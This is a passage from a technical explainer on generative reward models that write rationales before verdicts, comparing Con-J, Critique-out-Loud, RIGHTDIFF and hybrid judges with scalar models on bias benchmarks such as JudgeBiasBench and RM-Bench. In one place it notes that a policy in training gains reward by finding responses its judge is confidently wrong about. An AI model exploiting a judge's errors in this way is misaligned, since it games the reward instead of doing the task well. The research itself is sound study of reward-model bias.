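The theory does not depend on how a reward model produces its score. Lamparth and colleagues state that it also covers generative reward models and models that score responses against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Developers who correct one bias in such a model and check the result only on a fixed audit set face the same uncertainty about what a policy will do.

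## How does a reward model that writes rationales work, and why might it be less biased?

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a generative reward model that writes its reasons first can use them to reach its verdict. Designs differ in who writes the training rationales and in how the text is turned into a numerical score. The best argument for expecting less bias is that a judge that can work out which response is better has less need to rely on clues such as length. Ye and colleagues also tried to show mathematically that their own model, Con-J, would be less biased, but their derivation fails.

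### Reading a score from text

A generative reward model produces words, but the algorithms that train a policy need numbers. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes two common forms of judgement. A *pointwise* judgement rates one response, for example as 3 out of 5, and a *pairwise* judgement picks the better of two responses.

Whole-number ratings are coarse. GRPO learns from differences between the scores of several responses to one prompt, so if a judge gives all of them a 7, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, get a finer signal from the judge's probabilities. Their judges rate a response from 0 to 9. When a judge reaches the point where it writes the score, it has a probability $p(x)$ for each possible score $x$. The team rescales these ten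 probabilities to add up to 1 and uses the expected score as the reward:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

If a judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, the reward is the weighted average, 7.4. If it assigns 90% to 7 and 10% to 8 for another response, that response gets 7.1. Using only the most likely score would tie the two responses at 7.

GenRM, which the survey covers, uses the same idea with two words. It scores an answer by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct.

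A rationale complicates this calculation because the probabilities depend on the rationale written before the score. One sampled rationale may omit an error and lead to an expected score of 7.4, while another mentions it and leads to 3.2. The formula averages only over the digits that could follow a single rationale. To average over rationales too, the developer has to sample several and take the mean of their expected scores, which multiplies the compute required.

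Pairwise judgements are harder to turn into a reward than pointwise scores. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 pairs, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders, so Liu and colleagues mainly use pointwise scores. A pairwise judge can also favour whichever response comes first.

### A critique followed by a reward head

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has a reward head and also keeps the network's original output layer, which predicts words. The model first uses the original layer to write a critique $\hat c$ of the response. The reward head then computes a score $r(x, y, \hat c)$ from the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the critique.

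Training takes three steps. First, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes a critique of every chosen and rejected response, and the smaller model learns to imitate these critiques. Next, the smaller model writes its own critiques of the same responses, which replace the teacher's. Finally, the team adds a randomly initialised reward head and trains the whole model on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,\hat c_c) - r(x,y_r,\hat c_r)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

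The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model able to write critiques.

Replacing the teacher's critiques with the model's own in the second step matters because the finished reward head receives only the model's own. Training the head on the teacher's critiques instead lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 5.60 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.03 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

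The critique models were more accurate on RewardBench than scalar reward models built on the same base models, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. In best-of-16 selection, they improved the win rate by 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively. It isn't clear how much of this comes from reasoning before scoring, because the critique models were also trained on critiques written by the 405-billion-parameter Llama that labelled the training pairs, while the scalar models were trained only on its labels. The same Llama also judged the best-of-16 comparison, though it did not supply RewardBench's labels.

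Ankner and colleagues also tried averaging the reward over as many as 16 critiques per response. This helped only in RewardBench's reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points. When they examined that category more closely with the smaller model, accuracy rose consistently only on problems with solutions of one or two sentences. On longer solutions, accuracy fell once the number of critiques passed eight.

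### A judge that learns from its own judgements

Con-J, the generative reward model that Ye and colleagues developed, reads a prompt with two responses and writes a rationale, followed by the number of the response it judges better. It has no reward head and no teacher model. It starts as Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot that can already judge responses to some extent. Training uses preference pairs to select among the judgements this chatbot writes.

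In the paper's example, the prompt asks for the height of a box with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base of 16 square decimetres. The first response correctly answers 6, and the second answers 5. Con-J's training data for this pair come from the following steps:

1. The chatbot judges the pair eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program sorts the eight judgements by the label. A judgement is positive if it picks the chosen response. It is negative if it picks the rejected response or gives no clear verdict.
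3. The program pairs positive judgements with negative ones. The paper puts the maximum at four pairs, from an even split, although its pseudocode keeps every combination, which would make 16.
4. If all eight judgements agree, there is nothing to pair. The team then uses *hint-driven sampling*. One prompt tells the chatbot that the first response is better and asks for the rationale, and another prompt tells it the opposite. The two answers form one pair.

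The paper's text presents the hints as a remedy for cases where all eight judgements agree, but the pseudocode adds a hinted pair for every example.

The model then trains on these pairs with DPO. Let $p$ be the prompt with both responses, $j^+$ and $j^-$ the positive and negative judgements, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the original chatbot. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(j^+\mid p)}{\pi_0(j^+\mid p)} - \eta\log\frac{\pi(j^-\mid p)}{\pi_0(j^-\mid p)}\right)$$

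It has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss, but the items it compares are whole judgements, so the words of the rationale count as well as the verdict. The full objective adds a small imitation term, which raises the probability of positive judgements directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi(j^+\mid p), \qquad \alpha = 10^{-6}$$

Con-J's training and test data came from three commercial datasets, with about 120,000 pairs for text creation and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model agreed with the label. All five models start from the same chatbot.

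| Model | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained chatbot | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of positive judgements only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

Con-J is significantly more accurate than the scalar model only on text creation. Training the chatbot only to imitate correct judgements taught it almost nothing. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because correct judgements are worded alike even when they reach opposite verdicts. One pair might call for "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2", and another for "Answer 2 has logical errors, so the better answer is 1". A model that imitates both learns the shared wording, whereas DPO trains it to tell a right judgement from a wrong one on the same pair.

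### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Reinforcement learning treats the preference label as the correct answer to a reasoning problem. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 among the judges that learned to reason this way, and places Reward Reasoning Model in the same family. All four date from 2025.

For example, Wu and colleagues' own judge makes eight attempts to reason to a verdict on each preference pair. An attempt earns 1 for the right verdict, 0 for the wrong one and -1 for a badly formatted answer. GRPO then raises the probability of the attempts that score above the average of the eight. This is *outcome-only training*, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

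The judge of Liu and colleagues scores single responses, so its reward depends on how close it gets. If the reference score is $s$ and the judge writes $\hat s$, it earns

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. With a reference score of 8, a judge that writes 7 earns 0.99 and one that writes 2 earns 0.56. An invalid score earns -1.

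Before reinforcement learning, the judge had learned to imitate the reasoning and scores of a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning mostly taught the judge to finish its answers properly, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. So most of this judge's skill in judging came from the larger model.

Reasoning does not guarantee higher accuracy on standard tests. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-GRM (27 billion parameters) scores 88.5 on RewardBench, the better of two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 scores 91.4, and J1 (70 billion) scores 93.3. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scores 93.7. These models learned from different data, and many models now score above 90 on RewardBench, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

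### Criteria before the verdict

A judge writing a free-form rationale can praise whatever it happens to notice, so some designs make the judge write a rubric first and then apply it. A rubric written from the prompt alone may miss the point on which two responses differ. For example, two solutions to an equation may both look clear and complete but differ only in one line of algebra.

A judge that sees both responses while it writes the rubric can address that line. But Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, warn that it will often choose criteria that defend a preference it has already formed. Their own judge works in four stages:

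1. It lists the differences between the responses, with a quotation from each, and marks every difference as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
2. It turns the material differences into a rubric.
3. It decides, criterion by criterion, whether the first response wins, the second wins or they tie.
4. It weighs these results and names a winner.

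The judge learns the procedure from examples written by a much larger Qwen model, which produces each stage in a separate step and never sees the human label. At the rubric stage, the large model gets the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, so it cannot write criteria around features that the list leaves out. The team discards any example whose verdict contradicts the human label or whose quotations do not appear word for word in the responses. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge for the differences it cites as well as for its verdict.

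The separation applies only to the training examples. In use, the trained judge writes all four stages as one continuous text with access to both responses, so nothing prevents it from fitting the rubric to the response it already favours. The first stage has a similar weakness even in the training examples, because the large model reads both responses before it selects the material differences and could already favour one response.

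### Why written reasons might reduce bias

A scalar reward model judges a response in a single pass through its network, which Ankner and colleagues argue limits how well it can reason. A model that cannot determine which response is better may rely on length, even if the labellers are indifferent to it. If writing out the steps lets the model calculate correctly that 96 divided by 16 is 6, it has less need to rely on clues like length, even with the same training data.

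If the labellers favour longer responses, however, even a judge that assesses quality perfectly learns to reward length. Reasoning should therefore help least with biases the labellers share, and most with biases that come from the judge's own limited ability to assess quality and on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge can work out the answer.

Rationales could also supply information that labels lack, such as the calculation error or missing step that led to the choice. How much they add depends on their source. People who explain their own choices provide new evidence about what they value. A larger model passes on its biases along with its knowledge, and these can include preferences like GPT-4's for bold text. Con-J generates its own rationales, so people still contribute only one choice per pair.

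A developer can also check a written rationale against the response, whereas a scalar score gives no reasons to check. A program can reject a judgement if its rationale quotes a sentence that the response does not contain, as Chen and colleagues' filter does with training examples. But an accurate quotation does not show that the quoted passage decided the verdict. A judge that favours length could quote accurately from the longer response every time.

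### Con-J's theoretical argument

Ye and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect less bias from Con-J. The first treats the rationale as a second thing for the model to learn. They split a judgement into its rationale $j_r$ and its verdict $j_y$, and write the probability of a verdict as a sum over every rationale that could precede it:

$$P(j_y\mid p) = \sum_{j_r} P(j_y\mid j_r, p)\,P(j_r\mid p)$$

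They conclude from this that the bias in the data is spread across both the rationale and the verdict, so less of it affects the verdict directly.

The equation holds for any model that writes something before its verdict, even nonsense. Suppose a judge calls the longer response "more thorough" 90% of the time and always picks the response it called more thorough. It then picks the longer response 90% of the time. All of the bias passes through the rationale, and the verdict is exactly as biased as it would be without one.

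The next step of the argument is a loss function. The preprint gives it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum\log P(j_y\mid p) - \sum\log P(j_r\mid p)$$

Con-J writes its verdict after its rationale, so the first term should depend on the rationale as well. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the conference version of the same work, correct this:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum\log P(j_y\mid j_r, p) - \sum\log P(j_r\mid p)$$

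The corrected loss is the ordinary imitation loss, split at the point where the rationale ends. Con-J hardly uses that loss. In its objective, the imitation term raises the log-probability of a positive judgement with a strength of $\alpha$, or 0.000001. The DPO term starts with a strength of $\eta/2$. The value of $\eta$ for DPO is commonly around 0.1, which would make the DPO term 50,000 times as strong. Imitation alone also barely changed the chatbot's accuracy. We can therefore infer little about Con-J from any regularising effect the imitation loss may have, because Con-J learned mainly from the DPO loss.

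The argument also depends on the rationales containing less of the data's bias than the verdicts do. The preprint asserts this on the grounds that verdicts depend only on the preference labels. The conference version drops the assertion but still claims that rationales reduce the impact of bias on the verdict. However, the rationales also depend on the labels, because Con-J uses the labels to select them.

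Suppose the untrained chatbot argues from correctness in 80% of its judgements and from thoroughness in the rest, and that arguments from thoroughness always favour the longer response. If the longer response is correct, all eight judgements agree and repeated sampling produces no training pair. If it is wrong, the two kinds of argument disagree, and eight judgements include both kinds 83% of the time. Every pair from repeated sampling therefore comes from a case where length and correctness conflict. These pairs train the judge to argue from thoroughness if the labeller chose the longer, wrong response and from correctness if the labeller chose the correct one, so the rationales take on the leaning of the labels.

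Hints make the dependence stronger. When all eight judgements contradict the label, the chatbot has to write a defence of the labelled response, and DPO trains the chatbot to favour that defence over a criticism of the response. If the label is wrong, the training data then contain a justification for a bad answer. These cases may be rare, but hinted judgements as a whole account for 11.1 of the 18.8 points that Con-J gained over the untrained chatbot on text creation, and for 7.6 of the 21.6 points it gained on mathematics.

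These objections come from analyzing the formulas and the sampling procedure. They show that the argument gives no reason to expect Con-J to be less biased than a scalar model, but they do not show that Con-J is biased.

A better defence of Con-J is that repeated sampling can select only from rationales the chatbot is already likely to write, and few of those will praise a response for having three spaces between its words. To learn such a bias, the judge would have to repeatedly credit triple-spaced responses with virtues they lack, even though the text makes those claims unlikely. A scalar model would only have to adjust its weights in one direction. If so, rationales should protect best against biases towards features that nobody would defend in words. They should protect much less against biases towards length, structure and confident wording, which are easy to justify by calling the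 response thorough, clear or direct. This limits the defence, because these are among the most common biases in preference data.

The second theoretical reason is that Con-J has no new reward head. Ye and colleagues describe fine-tuning as if it included a penalty for moving away from the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

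Con-J may be less biased because it starts entirely from pre-trained weights, whereas a scalar model also has a head whose weights start out random. This explanation depends on the assumptions that some ideal set of weights fully encodes human values and that the pre-trained weights are closer to it than random ones would be.

A scalar model and Con-J differ little in their starting weights, because both start from the same pre-trained network and only the scalar model's small head is random. The argument makes more sense if it concerns behaviour. A scalar model's first scores are arbitrary, so it has to learn everything about what counts as better from the preference pairs. The chatbot behind Con-J can already compare answers before this training, though how useful its judgments are depends on the task. It agreed with labellers on 63.4% of mathematics pairs but only 53.6% of text creation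 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Con-J's training also ties the judge to its starting point, though not through the penalty in the formula. The DPO loss compares the probability of each judgement with the probability the original chatbot gave it. But the loss keeps falling as the gap between positive and negative judgements widens, so a bias that holds in every pair can still move the judge far from the original chatbot. Critique-out-Loud models lack even this advantage because, unlike Con-J, they have a randomly initialized reward head.

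Ye and colleagues also support their claim with an experiment that does not depend on the theory, in which planted biases did less damage to Con-J than to a scalar model. A second training target does not have to involve rationales, however. Ankner and colleagues cite an earlier method that regularises a reward model by keeping its original output layer and training that layer on the chosen and rejected responses themselves. A model that does not write rationales might therefore gain some of the benefit.

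### The cost of writing, and a hybrid

Writing hundreds of words takes far longer than computing one number. When Wu and colleagues timed their judge, the 4-billion-parameter version took 47 milliseconds to give a verdict immediately and 21 seconds when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter version took 117 milliseconds and 27 seconds, a ratio of about 230.

The delay matters most in reinforcement learning, where the judge has to score every response the policy writes. Liu and colleagues needed 32 GPUs for their reasoning judges and another 32 for the policy. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used more than 3,800 GPU-hours to train a policy of at most 8 billion parameters.

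Wu and colleagues' hybrid judge reasons only when it is unsure. It first assigns probabilities to "A" and "B" as its opening word, and a large gap between them counts as confidence:

$$C^I = \lvert P(A) - P(B)\rvert$$

A second measure, $C^T$, falls when more of the probability goes to words other than "A" and "B". If both measures are below their thresholds, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers the longer reasoning. Otherwise, it keeps the quick verdict. Each threshold is the average value of its measure on training examples that the quick mode got right.

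| Version with 8 billion parameters | Average accuracy on three benchmarks | Average time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 77.6 | 0.12 seconds |
| Reasoning on every pair | 84.2 | 26.1 seconds |
| Hybrid | 84.3 | 19.1 seconds |

The hybrid used 22.5% fewer tokens than full reasoning at the same accuracy. It took 44% less time on RewardBench but only 9.5% less on JudgeBench, a harder test where the judge was rarely confident. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong quick verdict in 25.7% of cases and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 18.1%.

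At 19 seconds per pair, the hybrid is still far slower than a scalar model. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 83.2 on the same three benchmarks without writing rationales, but Wu and colleagues report that it needed 20 million annotations, compared with the 20,000 examples in their own training set. On these figures, reasoning reduces the need for labelled data more clearly than it improves accuracy.

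The hybrid also weakens the case for lower bias, because reasoning can reduce bias only on pairs where the judge uses it. A strong bias can make the judge confident in a quick verdict. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that confident mistakes can go unreviewed, but they found few on their benchmarks. The judge settled 5,687 of 14,632 pairs without reasoning and got 214 of them wrong, and full reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those. Confident mistakes could be more common during policy training, because the policy gains reward by finding responses that the judge is confidently wrong about.

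## Are reward models that write rationales less biased in tests?

In an experiment on mathematics problems, writing a rationale before the verdict made a small judge less likely to follow a misleading cue in its training data. Broader tests do not show a general advantage for generative reward models. The best scalar models are about as hard to mislead as the best prompted judges, and much harder to mislead than several older judges trained to write their verdicts as text. On a benchmark that tests resistance to style, the generative models gain mainly on mathematics and code, and their average gain on chat is very small.

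### A misleading cue in the training data

Ye and colleagues planted cues in the training data of Con-J, their judge that writes a rationale and then a verdict. Each training pair had a correct mathematics solution, labelled as chosen, and a wrong one, labelled as rejected. In a share $\gamma$ of the pairs, the chosen solution also had a feature unrelated to correctness, so a model could predict those labels from the feature alone.

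For the format cue, GPT-4o rewrote the correct solution in a more conversational style and the wrong one in a more formal style. For the verbosity cue, GPT-4o restated the correct solution without adding information, and the team appended the restatement to the original. The team then tested each judge on a set of ordinary pairs and on a set with the cue reversed, where a judge relying on the cue would pick the wrong solution.

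The experiment compared three models that started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct: a scalar reward model, Con-J, and a version of Con-J that learned to give only a verdict. Con-J did better than the scalar model when the training data contained a cue. On the reversed tests, Con-J also did significantly better than its verdict-only version once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.2 for format and 0.33 for verbosity. On the ordinary tests, the two versions of Con-J were about equally accurate.

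Con-J and the verdict-only version had similar overall accuracy but differed in bias. In the conference version of their paper, Ye and colleagues trained both judges with the verbosity cue in every pair, then split the ordinary test pairs by length. When the correct solution was the shorter one, the verdict-only version picked it 47.1% of the time and Con-J picked it 58.7% of the time. To reach similar overall accuracy, the verdict-only version must have beaten Con-J when the correct solution was longer, as a judge that favours long answers would. The rationale reduced this bias but did not remove it, since 58.7% is less than nine points above chance.

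### Separating the rationale from the rest of the design

The verdict-only version is the best comparison for judging the effect of the rationale, because it shares Con-J's base model, output layer and general training method. But the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from learning to write rationales or from having one in context when the model gives its verdict. The team could have tested this by asking the fully trained Con-J for only a verdict.

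The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret because, besides the reward head, the two models also differ in their loss, their learning rate, and whether they see both responses at once. Seeing both responses probably matters little, because on ordinary data a scalar model that read them together was no more accurate than one that read them separately. The learning rate may matter more. The scalar model's was 18 times Con-J's, so Con-J may have changed less from the original chatbot.

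Much of Con-J's resistance seems to come from abilities the chatbot had before training. Ye and colleagues found that, in the reversed format test with $\gamma = 0.33$, the untrained chatbot was right on 85.6% of the pairs where Con-J did better than the scalar model, and on 49.8% of the pairs where Con-J did worse. Some of this gap is expected, because Con-J was trained from that chatbot and will tend to agree with it.

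Con-J also learned something useful from the biased data, since it was noticeably more accurate than the untrained chatbot on ordinary tests when up to two thirds of the training pairs contained the format cue. Ye and colleagues add that a judge that keeps its earlier standards could be difficult to teach preferences based on fundamentally different values.

Mathematics is a favourable setting for rationales. The cues were far more consistent than most patterns in real data, because they always accompanied the correct answer in the altered pairs. GPT-4o wrote the cues for both training and testing, so the judges may have learned its way of rewriting. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter base model and did not test sycophancy or confident wording.

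Ye and colleagues also trained a public version of Con-J on Skywork's preference pairs. On Chat-Hard, a part of RewardBench with subtle differences and distracting features, it scored 79.6%, compared with 44.8% for the chatbot before this training and 74.3% for GPT-4o. The comparison includes only generative judges, so it does not show how a scalar model trained on the same pairs would have scored.

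### Twelve biases across both kinds of judge

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to test many biases in many judges. They took human-labelled pairs of responses from HelpSteer3-Preference and added a feature that should not affect the verdict. Seven of the biases concern style: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertive wording, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail. For these, the team used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove the feature from the better response and add it to the worse one. For two biases about identity, they put a statement such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better response.

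The remaining three biases apply only to judges that read two responses together. To test for them, the team told the judge that most people preferred the worse response, separated the responses with a phrase about stopping to think, or changed the order of the responses.

The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts that were right before}}$$

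The published overall rate covers twelve biases for generative judges but nine for scalar models. The last column of the table therefore averages each judge's published rates over the nine biases tested in both kinds, weighting each bias by its number of test pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Kind | Published overall flip rate | Flip rate on nine shared biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted | 12.4 | 9.1 |
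| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 22.2 | 20.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Scalar | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Five other scalar models | Scalar | 20.6 to 26.6 | 20.6 to 26.6 |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | Fine-tuned generative | 23.9 | 27.6 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned generative | 31.6 | 33.7 |
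| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned generative | 38.5 | 46.7 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Fine-tuned generative | 42.4 | 51.8 |

The closest comparison is between Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge and the Skywork scalar model built on it. The scalar model has the lower flip rate on all nine biases, but the gap varies. For length, the rates are 12.5% for the scalar model and 41.2% for the prompted judge. For attractive formatting, they are 22.2% and 22.4%.

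This comparison shows that the ability to write reasons is a poor substitute for training on preference data. The scalar model was trained on a very large set of preference labels, while the prompted judge had no training in judging, so the comparison does not show that a reward head is better than a rationale. Zhou and colleagues likewise attribute the Skywork models' results to large, carefully curated preference data.

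They also conclude that strong reasoning protects generative judges from bias, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The evidence is mixed. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not class as a reasoning model, has a lower flip rate on the nine shared biases than DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini. The large prompted models also differ from the small ones in size and training, so their low flip rates may not come from reasoning.

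The high rates of the four fine-tuned generative judges are not strong evidence against rationales either. Judges such as Auto-J and Prometheus learned to imitate judgements written by GPT-4, so they could have acquired its preferences. The benchmark's main comparison also leaves out newer judges, such as RM-R1 and J1, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

### Problems with the flip rate

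A high flip rate can reflect a weak judge as well as a biased one. A judge that chose at random would favor no feature, yet it would reverse half of its correct verdicts when asked again. JudgeLM-7B was right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, so many of its correct verdicts may have been due to chance.

Comparing verdict changes in both directions helps distinguish bias from instability. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B changed 288 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 243 wrong verdicts to correct ones, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.056). Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts to wrong and 291 to correct. Qwen3-8B changed 766 to wrong and 303 to correct, which is much clearer evidence of bias. The added features therefore caused little net loss of accuracy in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork V2 models.

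Zhou and colleagues' filtering of the test pairs may also favour prompted judges. For the nine biases that both kinds of judge face, they kept a changed pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself a prompted judge, still agreed with the human label. This removed pairs where the rewriting had changed which response was better, but also pairs where the added feature had misled Gemini, and those may be the most likely to mislead similar judges. For length, they discarded 209 of the 500 sampled pairs. The remaining pairs could also be easier to judge, which might explain some of the flips to correct verdicts.

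Zhou and colleagues report that scalar models are especially vulnerable to statements of identity, with flip rates of 15.2 to 35.2% for gender and 18.0 to 55.0% for race. They describe this as evidence of discriminatory associations. But a judge might mark down a chatbot's answer that opens with "I am a woman" because the statement is irrelevant or false, rather than out of bias against women. A fairer test would compare several identities with each other and with an equally irrelevant statement about something else.

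### Biases that come from comparing two responses

The order of the responses had a large effect on Qwen3-8B in JudgeBiasBench. It was right on 86.4% of pairs when the better response came first, but swapping the responses made 45.8% of those correct verdicts wrong. It was therefore right in both orders on only 47% of pairs, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A claim that most people preferred the worse response also swayed the strongest judges, reversing 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 22.6% of Kimi-K2-Instruct's. The phrase about stopping to think, which made the second response look like a correction of the first, reversed 33.7% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct verdicts but only 7.1% of Qwen3-8B's.

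Developers can reduce position bias by running the judge on both orders of the responses, which doubles the compute, or by varying the order during training. Ye and colleagues shuffled the responses when they built Con-J's prompts, and reversing the order in testing had no significant effect on its accuracy.

Training on the quality of the rationale may also help. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes DECERT, a method that trains a judge on preferences between rationales as well as between verdicts. Without training on swapped pairs, it raised the share of pairs that a judge got right in both orders by up to 14.8 percentage points. That gain is relative to the base judges, so better judgement in general may account for part of it.

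### Training both kinds of judge against known biases

Zhou and colleagues also trained scalar and generative judges from the same base models, which gives a fairer comparison than their survey of existing judges. They added rejected responses written by GPT-4o to ordinary preference pairs. Each added response contained a subtle error and strongly displayed one of the tested features. For biases involving context or order, they changed the prompt or the order of the responses.

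The generative judge first imitated a small set of GPT-4o's written judgements, with 100 examples for each type of bias. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts in the right format. The scalar judge learned to score the chosen response $y_c$ above the ordinary rejected response $y_r$ and the extra ones $\tilde y_i$ all at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s(x,y_c)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y_c)/\tau} + e^{s(x,y_r)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(x,\tilde y_i)/\tau}}$$

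Here $s$ is the score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. With no extra responses and $\tau = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives results, in per cent, for judges built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Judge | Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after adding the bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
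| Generative | With bias examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Scalar | Ordinary | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 |
| Scalar | With bias examples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |

With ordinary data, the generative judge flips about ten points less often than the scalar judge. This supports Con-J's result with a newer base model and a wider range of tasks. The comparison is not exact, because the generative judge's rate covers twelve biases while the scalar judge's covers nine, and only the generative judge learned from GPT-4o's reasoning.

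Examples of the biases affect the flip rate more than the choice of judge does. They lower it by about 10 points for the generative judge and 18 for the scalar one, which leaves the two only 1.4 points apart. A scalar judge built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a flip rate of 9.3%, lower than either.

Both judges in the table may have overcorrected. After training on bias examples, each was about five points more accurate when the worse response had the misleading feature than on the original pairs. A judge that ignored the feature should do about equally well on both. The cause could be the same as for the overcorrections that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, because responses written to display a stylistic feature always lost in training. Filtering could also explain the gap if it made the changed pairs easier, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about two points less accurate on them than on the originals.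 To measure overcorrection, Zhou and colleagues would need pairs in which the better response has the feature.

Scores on general benchmarks changed little, though some fell. On JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness on difficult tasks, the generative judge fell from 53.4% to 49.7% and the scalar judge from 62.3% to 58.3%. The judges were also trained repeatedly on the same types of bias that the bias benchmark measures, so its results do not show how well they resist unfamiliar biases.

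Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the rationale. They replaced the initial training examples of written reasoning with examples that contained only the correct verdict, then applied the same reinforcement learning. This judge had a flip rate of 14.3%, compared with 14.1% for the judge trained on reasoning written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1 and 10.8% with GPT-4o. Training on written reasoning therefore lowered the flip rate by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on which model wrote it. Accuracy on the biased pairs hardly changed, ranging from 76.0 to 77.4% across all four judges.

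### Style on chat, mathematics and code

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content regardless of style. Its results by subject help to show whether generative reward models are less biased by style or just better at finding errors. If rationales mainly reduce stylistic bias, they should help on chat, where there is often no calculation to check, but if they mainly help a model work out the answer, the gains should appear in mathematics and code.

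Chen and colleagues compare their own judge, RIGHTDIFF, with several other models and report the results by subject. The table averages their figures for three scalar models and seven other generative reward models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Models | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three scalar models | 63.1 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 88.1 |
| Seven generative models | 63.7 | 74.1 | 60.7 | 83.1 |
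| RIGHTDIFF-8B | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 |

The seven generative models lead by 11 points on mathematics and 7 on code, but by less than a point on chat. JudgeLRM is an extreme case, with the highest mathematics score in the comparison (86.4%) and the lowest chat score (54.2%). This pattern fits the view that reasoning helps a judge find errors more than it helps it resist being swayed by style.

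The averaged models differ in base model and training data, so the averages don't isolate the effect of rationales. The scalar models are also fairly old, and Chen and colleagues do not include the Skywork V2 series. RIGHTDIFF shows that a generative model can do well on chat. It has the highest average over RM-Bench and RewardBench among the models tested, but the claim that it surpasses all open reward models is too strong. On RewardBench alone, it scores 86.1%, below the 90.4% of ArmoRM, a scalar model in the same comparison, and the 93.7% that Wu and colleagues report for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B.

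Wu and colleagues warn that RewardBench's mathematics pairs favour reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4, because the answers differ in format. On RM-Bench, Zhou and colleagues counted a generative judge as correct only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% for a scalar model. Their scores of 59.3% for the generative judge and 71.3% for the scalar model are therefore not directly comparable.

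### Rewarding the judge for finding relevant differences

RIGHTDIFF builds its criteria from the important differences between two responses. Its training data came from about 109,000 preference pairs. The judge first learned to imitate a much larger Qwen model's judgements on 50,000 of these, then trained on 5,000 pairs that were difficult but not impossible for it.

During that practice, its reward depended on both the verdict and the evidence:

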